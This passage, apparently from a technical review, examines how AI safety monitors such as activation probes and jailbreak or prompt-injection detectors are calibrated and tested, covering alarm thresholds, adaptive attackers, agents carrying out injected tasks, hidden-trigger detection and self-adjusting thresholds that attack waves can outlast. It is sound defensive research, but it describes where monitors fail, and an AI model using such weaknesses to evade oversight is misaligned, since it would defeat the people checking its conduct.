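|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 50% | 2% |
| Role-play | 30% | 10% |
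| Long documents | 15% | 30% |
| Uncommon languages | 5% | 80% |

The average miss rate is 12.5%. The worst 20% of attacks are the long documents and the uncommon languages, and their average miss rate is 42.5%. With $\alpha=20\%$, the overall miss rate is therefore at most 42.5% for any future mixture in which no type is more than five times ($1/\alpha$) as common as in the test. At $\alpha=10\%$, where a type can become ten times as common, the limit rises to 55%.

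A developer can also start from the highest acceptable miss rate and calculate the smallest $\alpha$ that satisfies it, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. A small value is good because even small subgroups then get acceptable results. If the developer in this example accepts a miss rate of 30%, the smallest $\alpha$ is 32.5%, so the monitor is acceptable only for mixtures in which no type becomes more than about three times as common.

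The limit covers new mixtures of the attacks already in the data and assumes the miss rate for each type stays the same. An attack type absent from the test has a share of zero, and multiplying that share by five leaves it at zero. The method therefore helps when the future mix of known attacks is uncertain, but it can't predict performance on new types.

If a developer calculates $W_\alpha$ by picking the subgroups with the highest observed miss rates, some will be included by chance, especially small ones. Li and colleagues instead use one part of the data to learn how error depends on $Z$ and another to calculate the worst-case average, and they correct for mistakes in the first step.

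They tried the method on four models that classify land use in satellite images, all with about 60% accuracy on images taken up to 2013. A model trained with invariant risk minimization had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images, had the best worst-case performance. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% overall and 38% in Africa. The others scored 51% to 53% overall and 31% to 33% in Africa. The worst-case search had identified the best model without using any later images. This is encouraging, but it was not a blind prediction, because the researchers included the CLIP model after earlier work had shown that it coped well with such shifts.

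In a second example, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones, even on the worst 5% of patients. But every model did much worse on these patients than on average, with up to six times the loss. Average results would have supported choosing the linear model but hidden how badly all the models did on some patients.

### Testers who adapt to the monitor

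Fixed test sets also don't show how well a security monitor works once attackers adapt to it. The US standards agency NIST argues that "evaluations need to be adaptive". Its example is an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which resisted earlier agent-hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor did. When testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the measured success rate rose sharply. Adaptive attackers have also defeated some detectors that passed static tests, including a probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, that had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts.

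Adaptive testing can also find new kinds of attack if the testers are free to invent them, rather than rewriting known requests as the red team did in Google's Gemini tests. But the result depends on the testers' skill, time and access. Successful attacks reveal real weaknesses, while a more skilled or persistent attacker might still succeed where the testers failed. Once the developer has retrained the monitor on the attacks the testers found, only a new round of testing can show whether it improved more broadly.

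The detection rate in such a test also differs from the share of attackers the monitor will stop. Suppose the monitor has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it, but will also set off about 47 alarms. An operator who suspends accounts after a few alarms will stop most such attackers early, so adaptive tests should record how many alarms the testers triggered before their first success.

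## Agent monitors tested with the alarm threshold fixed in advance

An operator has to set a monitor's alarm threshold before seeing the attacks it must catch, but researchers often set it afterwards, using harmless examples from the test data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) fixed every threshold before testing monitors in four settings. No monitor met Gao's standard for a usable alarm, which included catching at least 80% of positive cases at false-positive budgets of both 5% and 10%.

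### Freezing the monitor, then the threshold

Two of the settings reuse existing data. In one, the monitor flags McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes inputs. In the other, it predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B starts its reply, whether the model will refuse a request.

Gao ran new tests for the other two settings, both with a Qwen2.5-7B agent. In AgentDojo, the monitor predicts whether an agent that has just read a tool output containing an injection will carry out the attacker's task (what Sinha calls commitment). In ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for web agents, the monitor predicts before each browser action whether the agent will fail its task.

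Each setting compares a text classifier, an activation probe and a combination of the two. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what the monitor predicts, which text it may use, when it gives its score and what counts as one case.
2. Split the data so that no task or request appears in more than one part, and train the monitors on the first part.
3. Freeze the monitors, run them on a separate calibration set and record the highest score of each harmless case.
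4. Choose the lowest threshold that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% (or 10%) of harmless cases will exceed. If the calibration set is too small for this, set no threshold.
5. Run the test once, keep the runs that failed for technical reasons on record, and change nothing afterwards.

Only the two agent tests are fully prospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on the other two benchmarks.

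### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Setting a 5% threshold at the score that 5% of the calibration cases exceed often gives a true false-positive rate above 5%, because the cutoff in a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. When Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, the true rate was above 5% in about half of them.

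To be confident of staying within the budget, a developer has to set the threshold higher. The highest threshold that a sample can justify is its own highest harmless score. Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive budget, and let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless cases exceed. The highest score in the sample is too low a threshold only if every case in the sample scores below $t$. Each case does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so for $m$ independent cases the probability is $(1-\alpha)^m$. If the developer accepts a risk $\delta$ of exceeding the budget, then

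$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

The inequality changes direction because $\log(1-\alpha)$ is negative. With 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05.

| False-positive budget | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence | Harmless cases needed to meet the budget on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

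The last column applies a weaker guarantee, one of two that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses to set thresholds. This guarantee keeps the average false-positive rate across possible calibration samples within the budget. But a developer has only one sample, and if it contains 19 cases, there is a 38% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 5%.

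These are minimum sizes, and a monitor calibrated on only the minimum misses attacks that it could have caught within the 5% budget. With 59 cases, the threshold is the highest harmless score, which on average only 1.7% of new harmless cases will exceed. Gao had 372 harmless calibration cases for the refusal task and could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) avoids the minimum by assuming that the data follow a particular statistical model and using that model to estimate the missing tail of the distribution. This is risky for monitors because the few harmless cases with unusually high scores are the least likely to fit a simple model.

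The cases must also be independent. Suppose a developer has 59 harmless runs from only six tasks, and runs of the same task get nearly the same score. The sample then contains only about six independent cases, however many times each task is run. The chance that its highest score is too low a threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget is about $0.95^6$, or 74%, instead of the 5% it would be with 59 independent runs.

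### Counting alarms by step or by run

A monitor that scores every step of an agent's run has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} = 40\%.$$

Over 20 steps it is 64%. To keep the rate at 5% per ten-step run, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of steps.

Errors in the same run are rarely independent, so the calculation is only a guide. The false alarm rate per run could be anywhere from 5%, if the same runs cause all the false alarms, to 50%, if no run has more than one. The developer therefore has to count the harmless runs that raise an alarm. This can be done by recording the highest score in each harmless run and counting how many of those scores exceed the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues similarly count at most one alarm for each output sequence.

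Whether to measure the alarm rate per task or per step depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm stops the agent and calls a person, the operator cares about the rate per task. If it only triggers a quick automatic check, the rate per step determines how much compute the checks use.

### Three ways to fall short

The table gives Gao's results in percent, except for AUROC. ST-WebAgentBench is missing because no monitor there had a threshold.

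| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detected, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 0.3 | 37.8 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| High stakes | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 64.6 |
| High stakes | Both | 0.957 | 0.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
| Refusal | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8 | 71.9 | 8.7 | 77.8 |
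| Refusal | Both | 0.935 | 2.4 | 71.9 | 9.1 | 78.2 |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| AgentDojo | Probe | 0.803 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 57.9 |

On ST-WebAgentBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but there were too few calibration cases to set an alarm threshold. Although the test runs produced 2,237 scored steps, Gao treats all runs from the same task template as one case, and the calibration set had only 23 harmless templates. The procedure needs 29 for a 10% budget and 59 for a 5% budget. The monitors had a false-positive rate of zero only because, without a threshold, they could not raise alarms.

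On the refusal task, the probe caught only 72% of refusals at the 5% false-positive budget, even though calibration cases were plentiful. Removing the safety margin for 95% confidence would have raised this only to 75%. More calibration data wouldn't solve the problem, because too many refusals score no higher than the highest-scoring harmless requests. The high-stakes result is less clear because there were only 69 harmless calibration cases. The 5% threshold therefore had to be set at their highest score, and the combined monitor flagged just 0.7% of harmless test cases. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold and a higher detection rate.

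**The threshold doesn't transfer.** Every AgentDojo case contains an injection, and a false alarm means the monitor flagged a case in which the agent didn't carry out the injected instruction. At the 10% budget, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, and the other two monitors in 15. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so about four false alarms were expected. Gao calculates that 14 or more would have a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

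Calibration and testing used the same agent, benchmark and type of attack, and only the user tasks were new. AgentDojo pairs each user task with several attacks, so the 100 calibration cases were probably not all independent, which would make the 95% confidence too high.

### A high AUROC and no detections

On AgentDojo, a secondary probe that averages activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attack. At the 10% setting it caught four.

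Suppose, for example, that 8% of harmless attempts score above every attack and the other 92% score below every attack. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of harmless attempts misses every attack.

Gao's result is less extreme than it looks for two reasons. The AUROC compares individual attempts, while the detection rate counts cases of up to ten attempts each. The probe also raised no false alarms at either setting, so its thresholds were stricter than the budgets required, and lower thresholds might have caught more cases.

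Treating ten attempts as one case imitates a system that retries each task. When Gao counted only the first attempt and recalibrated, the text classifier caught 5 of 14 attacks at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 when ten attempts counted as one case. But single-attempt results are very unstable. The text classifier's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

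The results also differed between applications. All the attacks caught at the 5% setting were in the Slack application, and so were both of the text classifier's false alarms. The classifier's false-positive rate was 14% in Slack and 2.7% overall, so an operator who used the agent only for Slack would see about five times as many false alarms as the overall rate suggests.

Gao had planned for at least 40 positive AgentDojo cases and got 38. Instead of adding two more, Gao labelled the test as having insufficient support. With so few cases, catching 20 of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 69%. Both agent tests also use one layer of one small model, and the AgentDojo test covers a single type of attack. The tests are good evidence that these particular thresholds failed, but not of how often activation monitors fail in general.

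### Where activations helped

Adding activations to the text classifier raised detection of high-stakes inputs by 26 percentage points at the 5% budget (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% budget the gain was 8 points, which could be due to chance. For refusals, the gains at the same two budgets were 11 and 4 points, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

The published split of the refusal data breaks the rule in step 2, because 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data. On the remaining 762, the gains were still 8 and 3 points. Adding activations didn't help on AgentDojo. Gao had reason to expect this, because adding them had already slightly lowered the AUROC on the training data.

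A model computes its activations from the text, so an ideal text classifier could do at least as well as any probe. The gain from using a probe therefore depends on which text classifier a developer would otherwise use. For high-stakes inputs, Gao's text classifier was a simple one based on the words in the input. For refusals, the classifier also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which makes that comparison more demanding.

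Gao also retrained the refusal probe to rank cases well only where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the probe that worked better at that budget. However, Gao obtained this exploratory result after seeing the test data, and a version designed for the 5% budget did much worse than the original.

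### From curated prompts to real users

Thresholds can also fail when a developer sets them on curated prompts and then applies them to messages from real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four chat models in *Beyond AUROC*. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a sample of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions. A linear probe then flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the model.

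Sampling error in a sample of 200 could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not 20%. The more likely cause is that Dolly also supplied 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training examples. Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold based on Dolly is too low for real users' prompts. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real prompts, than from Dolly to either.

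Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the false-positive rate close to 5% or below, but it lowered the probe's average detection rate over 12 families of jailbreak from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Part of the original detection rate had come from flagging too many prompts. With a false-positive limit of 1%, the probe's detection rate was between 19% and 42%.

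The probe missed nearly all attacks from some families. One of these families, SAA, adds a fixed template and an optimized suffix to a harmful request. At the 5% budget, the probe caught almost none of the SAA attacks on three of the four models.

When attacks have similar scores, a small error in the threshold can greatly change how many a detector catches. MTK, another detector in the study, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of SAA attacks with a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' prompts, and 100% of the attacks with a threshold that flagged 7.6% of users' prompts. The SAA prompts in this test all make the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so their scores are close together and a slightly lower threshold catches them all.

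*SpecGuard* (2026), which detects hidden triggers planted in a model, has a similar weakness. Its signal separated triggered from clean prompts on chat, maths, coding and summarization, but the normal range of scores differed across these tasks. *SpecGuard* proposes keeping the detector and resetting the threshold on representative traffic.

Results look better when calibration and test runs come from the same source. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that uses the text of an agent's actions to predict whether its run will fail. With a threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. The test runs came from the same four benchmarks as the calibration runs, so the results don't show whether the threshold would work as well in a new application.

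### What unlabelled traffic can settle

Once a monitor is running, its operator can measure the alarm rate without labelling anything. If the monitor flags 100 of 10,000 independent conversations, the alarm rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. When attacks are rare, the alarm rate is also a good estimate of the false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier safeguards increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai.

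An alarm rate can't reveal attacks that the newer system missed, so Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers look for them. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't show what share of real attacks get through.

An alarm rate that stays on target can even be an artefact of the monitor's design. Some monitors adjust their own threshold to keep the rate constant. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, studies the rule

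$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $q_t$ is the threshold, $e_t$ is 1 if case $t$ raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet case lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the long-run alarm rate must equal $\alpha$, whatever the traffic contains.

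Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05 and a wave of attacks permanently raises all scores by 2. Atarmla proves that this produces about $2/0.05 = 40$ extra alarms in total, after which the rate returns to its target even if the attacks continue. An operator who logs the threshold will see it rise by 2, but will need to examine some conversations to tell whether attackers or new harmless users caused the rise.

Measuring the detection rate requires labelled attacks, including ones that the monitor missed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the precision of the estimate depends on the number of labelled positives, and that random sampling yields few of them when violations are rare. To estimate a detection rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points, a developer needs roughly 96 attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, finding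 that many means labelling about 96,000 randomly sampled conversations.

### Training and testing with a handful of positives

A few positive examples can be enough to train a useful probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on as few as one positive example to detect spam and dishonest answers. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

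With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate rose by 9 points for spam and 3 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains almost disappeared. Doubling the number of spam positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using the language model to multiply the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the model's style.

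The extra negatives didn't help as clearly on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tested the email-spam probes on text messages, training with one to ten positives and many negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate by 3 points. Spam is also a much simpler concept than a new form of misalignment, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge.

These measurements were possible only because there were plenty of labelled positives for testing, enough to make up half of each test set. A developer who has found three real cases of an agent hiding its mistakes has no such test set. Using all three for training leaves none for testing. If the developer holds them back for testing and the probe catches all three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. If the probe caught all of ten independent cases, the lower limit would be 74%.
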